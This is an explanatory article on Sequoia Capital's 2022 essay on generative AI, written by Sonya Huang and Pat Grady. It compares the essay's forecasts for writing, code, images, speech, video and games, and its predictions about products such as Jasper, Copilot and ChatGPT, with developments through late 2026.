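# Sequoia Capital's 2022 Essay "Generative AI: A Creative New World" and How Its Predictions Fared

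## What the essay said, and who wrote it

Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI: A Creative New World* is an essay about computer models that write text and code, draw pictures and synthesise speech, and about the businesses that founders might build on them. The American venture capital firm published it on 19 September 2022. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, partners at the firm, wrote it and listed GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, as a third author. They expected such models to change every industry in which people do original work. They also gave a rough timetable, listed likely products and proposed how companies would make money from them. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten weeks later, so the essay shows what well-placed investors expected just before the public took notice of these models.

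### The authors and their firm

A venture capital firm raises money from large investors and uses it to buy shares in young companies. Many of those companies fail, and the returns depend on the few that become very large. Sequoia has invested this way since 1972. It was an early backer of Apple and Atari, and by November 2025 it managed $56 billion, according to Garfinkle's *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward* (2025). In his profile on Sequoia's site, *Pat Grady*, Grady says that most of the money the firm invests comes from universities, foundations and other nonprofits.

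Grady joined Sequoia in 2007 and for about a decade led its growth investing, which means buying into companies past their early stages. He has run the firm jointly with Alfred Lin since November 2025. Huang joined in 2018 from TPG Capital and Goldman Sachs, according to INBOUND's conference biography *Sonya Huang*, and also works on growth investments.

The essay ends with a "Call for Startups", in which Huang and Grady write that Sequoia has already made a number of investments in the field and give their email addresses for founders who want to meet. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022), a newsletter issue from 30 September, said that Sequoia was "literally requesting people start new AI companies."

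The essay does not say which investments Huang and Grady meant. Sequoia had put money into OpenAI in 2021 and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, in 2022; both companies appear in Grady's profile and in Sequoia Capital's *Sonya Huang*. The essay singles out OpenAI's GPT-3 for praise without mentioning Sequoia's stake in the company. In *Generative AI Startups Are Burning White Hot*, Newcomer (2022) recalls breaking the news in October, a month after the essay's publication, that Sequoia was backing another AI company, Fireworks. These investments don't make the forecasts wrong. Huang had met the OpenAI team more than a year before ChatGPT, and she knew things that most commentators did not. But she and Grady stood to gain if founders and other investors came to share their view, so their errors are likely to lean towards optimism.

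In a postscript, Huang and Grady explain that GPT-3 did not write the entire article, but helped them past writer's block, produced whole sentences and paragraphs, and suggested uses for generative AI. They do not mark which passages came from the model, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-3 drafted any particular prediction. Midjourney, an image generator, produced the illustrations. This use of GPT-3 fits their assessment that models in 2022 were good for first drafts that a person then finished.

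### The technology in September 2022

Only a few generative systems had reached a wide public by then. GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, well enough to produce advertising copy or a short article. GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code in a programmer's editor, had gone on sale to all developers on 21 June for $10 a month (GitHub, 2022). Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turned written descriptions into pictures. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, and in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that one crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing." Anyone with a good enough graphics card could run it at home, and the licence permitted commercial use, as Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* explains. ChatGPT did not launch until 30 November, according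 to an account quoted by Willison (2023), and OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview.

### Analytical and generative AI

Huang and Grady begin by distinguishing two kinds of AI. Analytical AI, which they also call traditional AI, finds patterns in existing data to flag a fraudulent payment, estimate when a delivery will arrive or pick the next TikTok video. Generative AI produces something new, such as a poem, a product design or a piece of software. They write that until recently, machines had no chance of competing with people at this kind of creation.

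This distinction is more useful for sorting products than methods, because a language model writes by repeatedly predicting what should come next, a skill it learned by finding patterns in existing text. The term "generative AI" remained in use nonetheless. *Generative AI* (2023), an academic article, defines the field in much the same way, as the branch of AI that can create new content such as text, images or audio, and adds that people increasingly cannot tell the results from human work.

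The essay's commercial argument divides generative AI companies into two layers. Companies in the model layer, which Huang and Grady call the platform layer, train foundation models and sell access to them. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-3 or Stable Diffusion, on which many products can run. Companies in the application layer use somebody else's model to make products for end users. Huang and Grady's examples include Jasper, which sold a tool for writing marketing copy.

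Fine-tuning connects the layers by training an existing model further on narrower data so that it does a particular job better. A company that sells a contract-drafting tool, for example, could train a model on its customers' corrections. Huang and Grady expected applications to do this as their user data grew, which would improve quality in their specialty and also allow smaller, cheaper models. They pictured an application as a user interface with a "little brain" on top of the general model's "big brain." They used this picture to explain how an application company could keep its lead through a data flywheel, in which use improves the model and a better model attracts more use.

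### Four waves

To explain why all this should happen in 2022, the authors tell the recent history of AI as four waves.

In the first wave, before 2015, small models were the best available for understanding language. Companies used them for analytical jobs such as predicting delivery times and classifying fraud. The models were not expressive enough to write prose or code at a human level.

The second wave, the race to scale, runs from 2015 to the time of writing. It centers on *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, a neural network design that cuts training time by letting many processors work on a text in parallel. Transformers can also learn a new task from a few examples. Developers kept making them bigger. Huang and Grady write that the total amount of calculation used in training grew by a factor of a million between 2015 and 2020,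 and that over the same years models passed human scores on standard tests of handwriting, speech and image recognition, reading comprehension and language understanding.

Both pieces of evidence need some care. In its coverage of the essay, The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) reproduces a chart by Sevilla and colleagues, who found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Five years at that pace is ten doublings, or roughly a factor of 1,000. Sevilla and colleagues also identified a separate group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest. Going from an ordinary model in 2015 to one of the very large models in 2020 therefore gives a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Compute clearly grew, but the figure of a million describes the extremes, since reaching it probably requires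 starting from a rather small model and ending with the very largest. The essay credits its chart of test scores partly to an article in *Science* about computers that ace such tests and still make dumb mistakes, but its text omits that qualification.

The big models of the second wave were hard to run, expensive to use and mostly closed to outsiders. Huang and Grady describe a third wave, from 2022 onwards, that removes these obstacles. Compute gets cheaper, and new techniques such as diffusion models, which make an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, lower the cost of training and use. Access moves from closed tests to open ones, and in some cases to open source. They give no prices in this passage, but Stable Diffusion, released four weeks before the essay appeared, was strong evidence for the trend they described.

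The fourth wave is the arrival of "killer apps", products so useful that people adopt a new technology to use them. The authors date it "Now", but it is a forecast placed at the end of a history, and they support it mostly with an analogy. Smartphones brought GPS, cameras and constant connection, which made new kinds of application possible, and a handful of those became enormous. The authors expect large models to do the same. Elsewhere in the essay they concede that the application space has barely begun to develop and that the first products look "somewhat gimmicky and thin".

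Huang and Grady give one number for a product that people already relied on, writing that GitHub Copilot was generating nearly 40% of the code in projects where developers had installed it. GitHub's own claim, quoted in Thurrott's *GitHub Copilot is Now Generally Available*, was narrower, because the 40% applied to files in which Copilot was switched on, and to popular languages like Python. In *GitHub Copilot for Business is now available*, GitHub later gave its June 2022 figure as 27%, which is still a lot for a product that had just gone on general sale. This figure is presumably lower because it averages over more languages.

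### Forecasts, expectations and dreams

The essay's claims vary widely in strength, and how well it fared depends a good deal on which ones you judge it by.

Nearly all of the essay's dated forecasts are in its timeline chart, a table of models' expected abilities by year up to 2030. Huang and Grady introduce the chart with a warning that "2025 and beyond is just a guess", so only the forecasts for the first little over two years come without that caveat.

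At least one forecast with a timeframe has since disappeared from the essay. The Chinese business site Huxiu reprinted the English original below a translation on 28 September 2022, under the title *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?* ("AI creation, a trillion-dollar business?"). In that copy, Huang and Grady (2022) describe video and 3D models as "further behind" and expect the first foundational ones within one to two years. The passage on Sequoia's site now reads that such models are coming along quickly and that research groups are releasing them "as we speak". Sequoia evidently updated the page after Huxiu copied it, so anyone who judges the essay by the current version will miss a testable prediction.

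Most of the essay's other predictions have no date. Written output will get longer and better "over time", and drafts will improve until people can use them as the final product. New companies will begin as plug-ins to existing software and later try to replace it. Generative AI could make billions of workers at least 10% more efficient or creative, and so has the potential to create trillions of dollars of value. A few predictions have a rough timeframe. Tools like Copilot should affect programmers' productivity in the near term, while building complex game scenes from a verbal description is "probably a long way off". Predictions with such loose timing can turn out true, but it is hard to show that they are late.

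The authors also describe what they call dreams. Looking "multiple decades out", they imagine memos that write themselves, 3D printing of anything a person can think of, a Pixar-style film made from a text description, and game worlds that appear as fast as players can dream them up. They write that these things "may just enter the realm of the possible", but only if progress continues at its recent rate and follows a "Large Model Moore's Law", by analogy with the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also call it a dream that the cost of producing one more piece of creative or knowledge work could fall towards zero.

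The essay gives a paragraph to each of eight kinds of application, but only two sentences to "Hurdles and Risks". It concedes that business models and technology still have kinks, and that questions of copyright, trust and safety, and cost are far from resolved, but it does not explain what those questions are.

### Early reception

The first readers tended to drop the essay's qualifications. On 3 October, the AI news site The Decoder presented the essay as an influential investor's next big bet and identified that bet as the "Large Model Moore's Law", a phrase Huang and Grady had used only once, in their passage about the distant future. The article otherwise follows the essay closely, including its discussion of hurdles. It closes with a forecast from David Holz, the head of Midjourney, who thought game consoles might generate whole worlds in real time within ten years. *Sequoia Capital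 Goes All-In on Generative AI*, a Marketing AI Institute post for marketers, went further and reported that Sequoia predicted the marginal cost of knowledge work would fall to zero. The institute's founder, Paul Roetzer, found the 10% estimate too cautious and thought a three- to fivefold gain in productivity was plausible.

The day after Huang and Grady's essay appeared, Motamedi (2022), a partner at the rival firm Greylock, published *Words into Action*, a similar piece on language models and the products to come. Workweek listed two more from the same weeks. Sequoia followed up in October with a map of companies in the field. By January the *New York Times* had quoted the essay's line about trillions of dollars among investors' "sweeping proclamations of disruption", in *A New Area of A.I. Booms, Even Amid the Tech Gloom* (Griffith and Metz, 2023). Griffith and Metz reported that investors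 had put at least $1.37 billion into generative AI companies in 2022, almost as much as in the previous five years together. It is unclear how much of that the essay prompted, since ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion arrived in the same months.

Pat Grady and Sonya Huang discussed their essay on a podcast from NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most generative AI models run on. The episode was posted in January 2023. According to NVIDIA's summary, *Sequoia Capital’s Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI*, they argued that the technology could transform art, design and media by producing personalised work on a scale no human could manage. They also discussed biased or harmful outputs and the need for responsible use and regulation, which the essay had covered only with the words "trust & safety".

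Later that month, in AI Business' *There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'* (2023), a University of Cambridge researcher objected to the term itself. The researcher pointed out that programs had generated text since ELIZA, a chatbot from 1964, and argued that parts of the AI industry and its investors had manufactured some of the term's popularity. The history is right, though ELIZA could not write working code. The point about investors fits Sequoia fairly well, since its essay included a call for founders and a map of the market.

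In September 2023, Huang and Grady published Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two*, this time with GPT-4 as their co-author. In it, they listed what they had got right and wrong.

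## What models would be able to do by 2030

The Decoder reprinted Huang and Grady's timeline chart in October 2022, with a caption summarizing its prediction that by 2030, generative AI for code, language and images would largely replace human labour or comprehensively complement it.

GitHub Copilot already complemented programmers' work in 2022, but replacing a programmer takes a model that can do the whole job. Huang and Grady left both possibilities open, writing that generative AI was on its way to being "better in some cases than what humans create by hand", that it might take over some functions completely, and that in others people and machines would work together. As of December 2026, the deadline is more than three years away, so the evidence can only show whether models are ahead of or behind schedule.

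Workweek listed text, code, images and video as the essay's four areas. The prose also covers speech, 3D models and games.

| Output | Huang and Grady's view of models in September 2022 | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Decent at short and medium-length generic writing, mostly for first drafts | Better, longer and more specialised writing "over time" |
| Code | Already making programmers much more productive | A big effect on productivity in the near term, and coding by people who cannot program |
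| Images | Popular, with a growing range of styles and editing techniques | Drafts that improve until people can use them as the final product |
| Speech | Good enough for everyday uses, but short of the standard for film and podcasts | No date |
| Video and 3D | "Further behind" | First foundational models within one to two years |
| Games | Useful soon for textures and background skies | Complex scenes from a verbal description, "probably a long way off" |

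### The video forecast that Sequoia rewrote

In *Generative AI*, Huang and Grady originally predicted that the first foundational video and 3D models would arrive in one to two years. This is the easiest of their forecasts to test, but Sequoia later removed it, changing the sentence to say "as we speak". Sequoia probably made the edit because of two announcements at the end of September 2022.

On 29 September, ten days after the essay came out, Meta announced a system that turns a line of text into a short video. The examples in Meta AI's *Introducing Make-A-Video* (2022) include a dog in a superhero cape flying through the sky and a spaceship landing on Mars. The main obstacle had been data, since the web has billions of captioned pictures but far fewer captioned videos. Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Video*, got round this by training their model on captioned pictures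 to learn what things look like and how people describe them, and on uncaptioned video to learn how things move.

To produce a clip, the model first generated 16 small frames. One network then added frames in between, and two others enlarged the result. The frames grew from 64 by 64 pixels to 768 by 768, according to Popular Science's *Meta is pivoting to video with its new AI generator*, so the enlarging networks had to fill in more than 99% of the pixels. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound.

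Ben Poole of Google Research and colleagues published a counterpart for 3D objects, *DreamFusion* (2022), at about the same time. They faced a similar problem, because no collection of captioned 3D models was large enough, so they used Google's image generator, Imagen, instead. Their program starts with a random 3D scene and renders it from some angle. Imagen then supplies a correction that would make the picture fit the description better, and the program adjusts the scene accordingly. After many rounds from many angles, the scene becomes an object that looks right from every side.

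Four days later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called Make-A-Video's results "really, really impressive" in issue 304 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that developers only needed to "turn the crank on dataset scale and network complexity" to get longer and more varied video. Discover Magazine's *AI Turns Text Into Videos And 3D Models* predicted that such services would probably spread across the web within months. It also reported that neither Google nor Meta had let the public use its system, and that both gave bias as a reason.

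How accurate the forecast was depends on what counts as a foundational model. If any working research system counts, the first ones appeared within ten days and Huang and Grady had been too cautious. But elsewhere in the essay they treat foundational models as ones that other companies can build products on, and nobody outside Google or Meta could build on these two. By that definition, their original forecast was about right and the sentence that replaced it was premature. By September 2023 they could point to a festival, run by the video company Runway, of films that people had made with AI tools.

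Sequoia's change is hard to date. The new wording best fits the first days of October 2022, but a later date is possible. Huxiu's reprint of 28 September still has the old wording, but Huxiu took its text from Sequoia's Chinese channel, which may have copied the English some days earlier. Sequoia's page also has an invitation for founders to apply for a programme in autumn 2023, so somebody was still updating the page, or at least its template, that year.

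### "Nearly a decade"

In Sequoia Capital's 2023 review, *Act Two*, Huang and Grady listed the speed of progress first among the things they had got wrong. A year earlier, they wrote, they had expected to wait "nearly a decade" for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and speech that did not sound mechanical. They now thought the future had arrived "at warp speed".

Nearly a decade from 2022 is about 2031, which roughly fits a chart that ends at 2030. The standards for code match less well. The Decoder took the chart to mean that models would largely replace or comprehensively complement human coders by then, and a program that codes like an intern would not replace many of them. The text of the 2022 essay was also more optimistic about code, predicting a big effect in the near term, and it gave no date for speech. The review therefore probably makes the old forecast sound slower than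 it was, and progress since then more surprising.

Huang and Grady's examples don't quite show that the three things had arrived, either. For speech they cite voices from the start-up ElevenLabs on TikTok. Their standard in 2022 was film and podcasts, where a listener may hear the same voice for an hour, and a TikTok clip is a much easier test. For video they cite Runway's festival, but human filmmakers chose, cut and arranged those clips, and festivals show the best submissions. In early 2024, models still struggled to make a clip longer than three or four seconds, according to *There is no god tier video model but there is something better*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Films cut often, so short clips can be enough for many scenes. The bigger difficulty is keeping an actor's face and the room behind it the same after each cut.

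Huang and Grady give no example of intern-level code in that passage, and they later dated it differently. In Sequoia Capital's *2026*, published in January 2026, they describe the AI applications of 2023 and 2024 as "talkers" with limited impact. They write that coding agents able to work for hours, notice their own mistakes and decide what to do next had crossed the threshold only "in the last few weeks". Most people would expect an intern to do these things. By this account, intern-level code arrived about two years after Huang and Grady had said it was here, but still about five years before they had originally expected it.

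### Writing

Huang and Grady expected models to progress from short first drafts to longer pieces that need no human finishing. Models have made most of that progress for ordinary professional documents. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations, experts compare a model's work with a human expert's work on the same task. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that the best model in early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, produced work that experts judged as good as or better than the human's in about 71% of comparisons.

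Counting ties in the model's favour raises its score slightly. If the model and the human were equally good, the model would score 50% plus half the share of ties, so it would reach 71% only if 42% of the comparisons were ties. If fewer were ties, experts preferred the model more often than the human. SemiAnalysis cautions that the tasks lean towards unusually specific digital work. A precise brief helps a model, but in most jobs a good part of the work is finding out what the client wants.

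Longer writing has improved less. In *I wrote an AI textbook* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes models as stagnant at long-form non-fiction and finds that they struggle to organise even well-established science and present it compellingly. One author's judgement of a task he had just done himself is weaker evidence than a blind comparison, but Lambert is otherwise very optimistic about AI and knows the subject he tested it on.

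People use these tools for nearly every kind of text. *Advances in artificial intelligence*, an academic review of AI in the creative industries, lists articles, blog posts, essays and reports as examples. It mostly describes tools that assist a writer, for example by analysing tone or suggesting clearer wording, which is closer to "complement" than to "replace".

### Code

Code generation has advanced fastest. When Huang and Grady wrote their essay, the leading product suggested the next few lines of code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review named after the practice of describing software in plain words and letting a model write it, traces the field from the rule-based autocompletion of the 1990s to OpenAI's Codex in 2021 and then GitHub Copilot. Next came the agents of 2024 and 2025, which work across all the files of a software project without a person directing each step.

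One way to measure such agents is by the length of the tasks they can finish. The research organisation METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate, such as half the time. Grady and Huang cite METR's finding that this length doubles about every seven months, and they estimate that agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026. At that pace, agents would reach a full working day after four doublings, in the spring of 2028, which matches Grady and Huang's forecast of day-long tasks by 2028. They extend the same curve to tasks that would take an expert a year by 2034 and a century by 2037, but those dates assume the pace holds for another decade.

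So far the predicted curve looks too slow. By late 2026 the strongest models often, if not reliably, finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Turning an old video game's machine instructions, which people can hardly read, back into code that a programmer can edit used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). The site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. Models have gone well past interns on this task, but it suits them unusually well because it comes with a finished answer to check against, which few software jobs do. An agent can compile its code, compare the result with the original game and keep trying until the two match.

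### Images and speech

A picture made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in August 2022, before the essay appeared, so by one standard an image model had already beaten human artists. But the picture won in a category for digital art by emerging artists, and its maker had tried hundreds of prompts and retouched the result. The judges were comparing other entrants' work with an image that a person had selected using a very productive tool. Discover Magazine's claim that the picture had beaten "every human artist in the process" therefore goes too far.

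An illustrator's client usually wants more than one good picture. The same character has to appear on twenty pages, or the same bottle in every advertisement, and the client will ask to change only one corner of a picture. Developers soon began to work on these problems, and in 2023 Huang and Grady pointed to Midjourney's new controls for extending a picture beyond its frame and redoing part of it. These tools make a model more useful to professionals, but someone still has to see what is wrong with the picture.

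The 2023 verdict has probably held up best for speech. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI in the creative economy, describes ElevenLabs as the dominant supplier of the audio in much new AI video. Film was one of the two demanding uses that Huang and Grady named in 2022. Wide use suggests that producers find the voices good enough to publish, though it doesn't prove that listeners can't tell them from human ones.

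### Video and games

Video models improved a lot between Make-A-Video and late 2025. OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, generates sound along with the picture and can keep a scene consistent across several shots. According to a16z, it can also write a short script from a brief prompt and "direct" it, though its sound may lag behind the picture. Google's Veo 3 synchronizes the two better.

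Video clips have remained short. The investment firm Activant Capital gave six leading models the same prompt and asked each for eight seconds of video at 720p, well below cinema resolution. It found no overall leader.

Professionals generally seem to value control more than spectacle. *Dream machine* reports that Sora 2 gets the most press and has the best physics within a single clip, but that filmmakers tend to choose Veo 3.1, which holds a story together better and gives them more control over camera and lighting. This is partly based on the author's impression of filmmakers they know, so it may not hold for the whole industry. Still, it suggests that by 2026 the models were good enough for filmmakers to be choosy about them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles of the Sora team called Sora 2 a "GPT-3.5 moment for video", after the language model behind the first ChatGPT.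 That comparison placed the technology at an earlier stage than headlines suggested, since people found GPT-3.5 very useful but much better models soon followed.

Huang and Grady were cautious about games, but progress came sooner than they seem to have expected. It came through world models, which a16z's *AI is learning to build reality* describes as models that generate an environment and simulate how things in it move and respond. The user of an ordinary video model waits for a finished clip, but a world model has to produce each new frame right after the player presses a key. It also has to remember what was behind the player a moment ago.

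David Holz of Midjourney guessed well in October 2022 when he said that AI might produce content in real time, at 30 frames a second, in as little as two years. Decart, a start-up backed by Sequoia, launched its game world Oasis in late 2024. In Sequoia Capital's *Decart’s Dean Leitersdorf on AI-Generated Video Games and Worlds*, Leitersdorf, who heads Decart, called Oasis the first video model to run in real time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 followed in 2025 at 24 frames a second, according to *World Models Race 2026*, a blog post by Introl, which builds data centres.

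These systems only partly fulfil what the essay describes. Huang and Grady wanted scenes and models that are "riggable", meaning that an animator can attach a skeleton to a figure and move it. A player can explore a world that a model generates frame by frame, but the model produces no figure for the game's designer to rig. A full game also needs rules and goals that stay the same after an hour of play, and keeping a world consistent for even a few minutes was an achievement for Genie 3.

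### One piece, steady work and a whole job

Whether models are better than professionals depends on how much of the professional's work the comparison includes. Models are often better at producing a single short piece. The person using the model can generate fifty versions and enter the best one, as happened in Colorado. A GDPval task is similar in that it has a clear brief and one result to judge.

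Steady work is harder because the worst results matter as well as the best. Suppose a model matches or beats an expert on 71% of tasks, and each result is independent of the others. The model would then do so on ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time. The expert would almost never win ten in a row either, so this doesn't show that the expert is better. The more important unknown is how bad the model's work is on the other 29%. A slightly clumsy paragraph and an invented legal citation count as the same loss in a preference score, but an employer would forgive the clumsy paragraph and might dismiss someone for the invented citation.

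A whole job also requires deciding what to do and noticing when the result is not good enough. The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do this on tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), grading by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of six recent models met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

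Epoch is a small organisation with high standards, and many employers would accept weaker work. How the models failed is more informative than their scores. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to let a model decide when its own draft is finished.

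## Which products would be built

Huang and Grady expected models to reach most people through products that other companies built on top of them. Their landscape diagram sorted this market by medium, such as text, code or images. For each medium, it showed the models as a platform, with the types of application that might run on it placed above. The Decoder read the diagram as showing text, code and images ahead, with speech, video and 3D catching up.

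In October 2022 Huang released a second chart, which named companies. It had appeared in The Decoder by 19 October. Five days later Huang posted a new version and thanked the "hundreds of folks" who had sent in additions and edits. Data Phoenix's *Gen AI market map by Sequoia Capital venture investors* reproduces the post. The writing tools on the chart included Copy.ai, Contenda, Copysmith, Hypotenuse and Writer. The essay had described an application layer that had barely begun, but most of these companies must already have existed when it came out.

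The essay's text covers eight areas, and in six of them the main customers are professionals who make things to order. Marketing teams need a lot of short copy quickly. Lawyers and screenwriters would get writing assistants specialized for their work, and programmers, game studios, advertising agencies and product designers would get faster drafts and prototypes. The other two areas, art and social media, are mostly for amateurs, who could try out styles that once took a lifetime to master and share the results with each other. Code is also partly for amateurs, because Huang and Grady thought coding by ordinary consumers might be an "even bigger opportunity" than helping programmers.

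### How the products would work

Most generative AI products in 2022 were plug-ins, small additions to software that people already used. Copilot worked inside a programmer's code editor, other tools made images inside Photoshop, and Midjourney ran as a bot on the chat service Discord. In *Generative AI*, Huang and Grady list only four stand-alone products: Jasper and Copy.ai for marketing copy, Runway for video editing, and Mem for taking notes.

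"Generative AI: A Creative New World" described a plug-in as a clever way to start. A new company needs users to improve its model, and needs a good model to attract users. A plug-in gives it access to people who already use the host program. Once the company has enough users, it can build a complete product and try to replace that program.

Most demonstrations in 2022 were "one-and-done", meaning that the user typed a request and either kept the result or tried again. Huang and Grady also predicted that users would increasingly refine results by asking for changes and variations, and that drafts would eventually be good enough to use as they were.

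"Generative AI: A Creative New World" also predicted that the winners would choose specific problems, such as code, design or gaming, "rather than trying to be everything to everyone." Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute agreed, and expected that the killer apps would each serve a single industry, such as insurance or media, and be built on a general model like GPT-3.

### A product for everything

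ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, contradicted two of these predictions because it was a standalone website, not a plug-in, and it was general-purpose. It had no obvious place in the landscape diagram, since it wrote both prose and code and wasn't a specialized tool for work such as copywriting or law. When Huang and Grady redrew the diagram in 2023, they sorted companies by use instead of by medium, partly because so many products now handled several media.

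Huang and Grady also missed much of what people would want from such a product. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study of conversations, conducted by OpenAI and a Harvard economist when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Writing made up 28.1% of conversations, which fits the essay. But in nearly half, people wanted guidance (28.3%) or information (21.3%), which none of the essay's eight areas covers. They had started from the difference between analysing and creating, which probably led them to look for customers among people who create things for a living.

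The essay's prediction about iteration was much more accurate. In a chat, the user can reply that a paragraph is too long or that the code doesn't run, and the model revises its earlier attempt. Image and video companies built their own versions of this, such as Runway's Director's Mode, which gives the user camera-like controls.

The plug-in strategy was vulnerable because the owner of the host program could add a model too, as Adobe and Google had both done by 2023. Many other companies wanted customers and staff to be able to ask a model about the company's manuals, product lists or staff rules, according to Sequoia Capital's *The New Language Model Stack*. ChatGPT then became a host itself. At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) introduced apps that run inside ChatGPT, so established software could become a plug-in to the AI product. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI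 on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman, who runs OpenAI, describes a more ambitious goal of a personal service that remembers the whole context of a user's life and works across all their other services.

Specialised products make more sense in business. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Sonya Huang on AI application layer winners, humanoid robotics timeline* (2025) summarises an interview in which Huang pointed to Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Sierra, which handles customer support. Both fit into how their customers already work. Sequoia has invested in both, so Huang is not a neutral judge, but the reasoning is plausible. A law firm will pay for a tool that follows its procedures, while a consumer who wants a recipe and a cover letter has little reason to open two apps.

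### From first visits to daily use

In Sequoia Capital's 2023 review, Huang and Grady counted the arrival of killer apps among their correct predictions. They wrote that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in six weeks, compared with two and a half years for Instagram and four for Facebook. Their other examples were GitHub Copilot, Midjourney and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Of these four examples, only Copilot and Midjourney had appeared in the 2022 essay.

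The same review contains the best evidence against this claim. Huang and Grady reported that few people kept using the new apps and that demand for many had begun to level off. In the median generative AI app, only 14% of a month's users were active on a given day. They concluded that people did not yet find enough value in these products to use them daily.

Multiplying this ratio by 30 gives how many days a month the average monthly user opens the app. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* gives later figures from the data company Yipit for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

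| App | Share of monthly users active on a given day | Days a month for the average user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2023 | 85% | about 26 | Sequoia Capital |
| Some of the best consumer companies, 2023 | 60–65% | 18 to 20 | Sequoia Capital |
| Median generative AI app, 2023 | 14% | about 4 | Sequoia Capital |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 36% | about 11 | a16z |
| Gemini, 2025 | 21% | about 6 | a16z |

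ChatGPT had become a regular habit by 2025, though much less of one than WhatsApp. Huang said in May 2025 that ChatGPT's ratio of daily to monthly users now matched Reddit's and was approaching Google's. It is harder to tell how much the ratio had risen. TBPN Digest gives ChatGPT's earlier figure as 14%, but in the 2023 review that was the median for all generative AI apps, and ChatGPT, as the most popular, may well have been above it already.

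ChatGPT's total weekly audience tripled between February 2025 and September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million that October and 900 million in February 2026. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 but was still on the verge of it in July 2026. By 29 September it reported 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). In early December the figure was still "over 1.2 billion", and more than 100 million of those users, about one in twelve, paid, according to the Chinese site DoNews's *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

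A weekly user may open the app only once a week, so these totals don't show how much people rely on it. OpenAI also says that six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and do nearly twice as many kinds of work with ChatGPT, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If OpenAI counted only people who were still active after six months, part of the increase reflects light users dropping out. Even so, a product that over a billion people open every week is a killer app by any ordinary standard, and Huang and Grady were right that one was about to appear.

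### The products the essay named

The essay's examples had mixed prospects once ChatGPT arrived. Jasper looked strongest at first. In late 2022 it raised $125 million and had more than 70,000 paying users, according to *Generating Investment*. It also offered a browser extension that suggested anything from a single word to a whole article, so even one of the essay's few stand-alone products was partly a plug-in. But Jasper ran on OpenAI's models, and within weeks OpenAI offered the public its own writing tool, ChatGPT. If 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025 wrote marketing copy with it, that would be 7 million people, about a hundred times the number of paying users Jasper had in 2022.

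Copy.ai had the same problem and also competed with many similar start-ups. In their review, Huang and Grady named copywriting as one of the few categories that were already overcrowded in 2022. Mem faced a slower threat from assistants that remember a user's conversations and emails, which do much of what people want from a note-taking app.

Runway and Midjourney were in a better position because they made their own models. The essay lists Runway as a video editor, but the company soon became known for generating video. *Deploying Foundation Model Powered Agent Services*, a 2024 survey, describes its Gen-2 model as turning text, images or existing clips into new video. The team behind the Oscar-winning film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* had used Runway's tools, according to Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI Is Exploding. These Are The Most Important Trends To Know*. Midjourney reportedly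 reached hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by September 2023 with a team of eleven. It operated inside Discord, making it one of the best examples of Huang and Grady's advice to start where the users already are.

The other is GitHub Copilot, which attracted more than a million users within about a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *Developer Tools 2.0*. The 2024 survey still called it the most widely adopted tool for generating code. It was an unusual plug-in, though, because Microsoft controls both GitHub and the widely used code editor VS Code. Copilot therefore never had to compete with the owner of its host program. *Developer Tools 2.0* suggested that start-ups might drop the plug-in and rebuild the whole application, which is the second half of the strategy in the 2022 essay.

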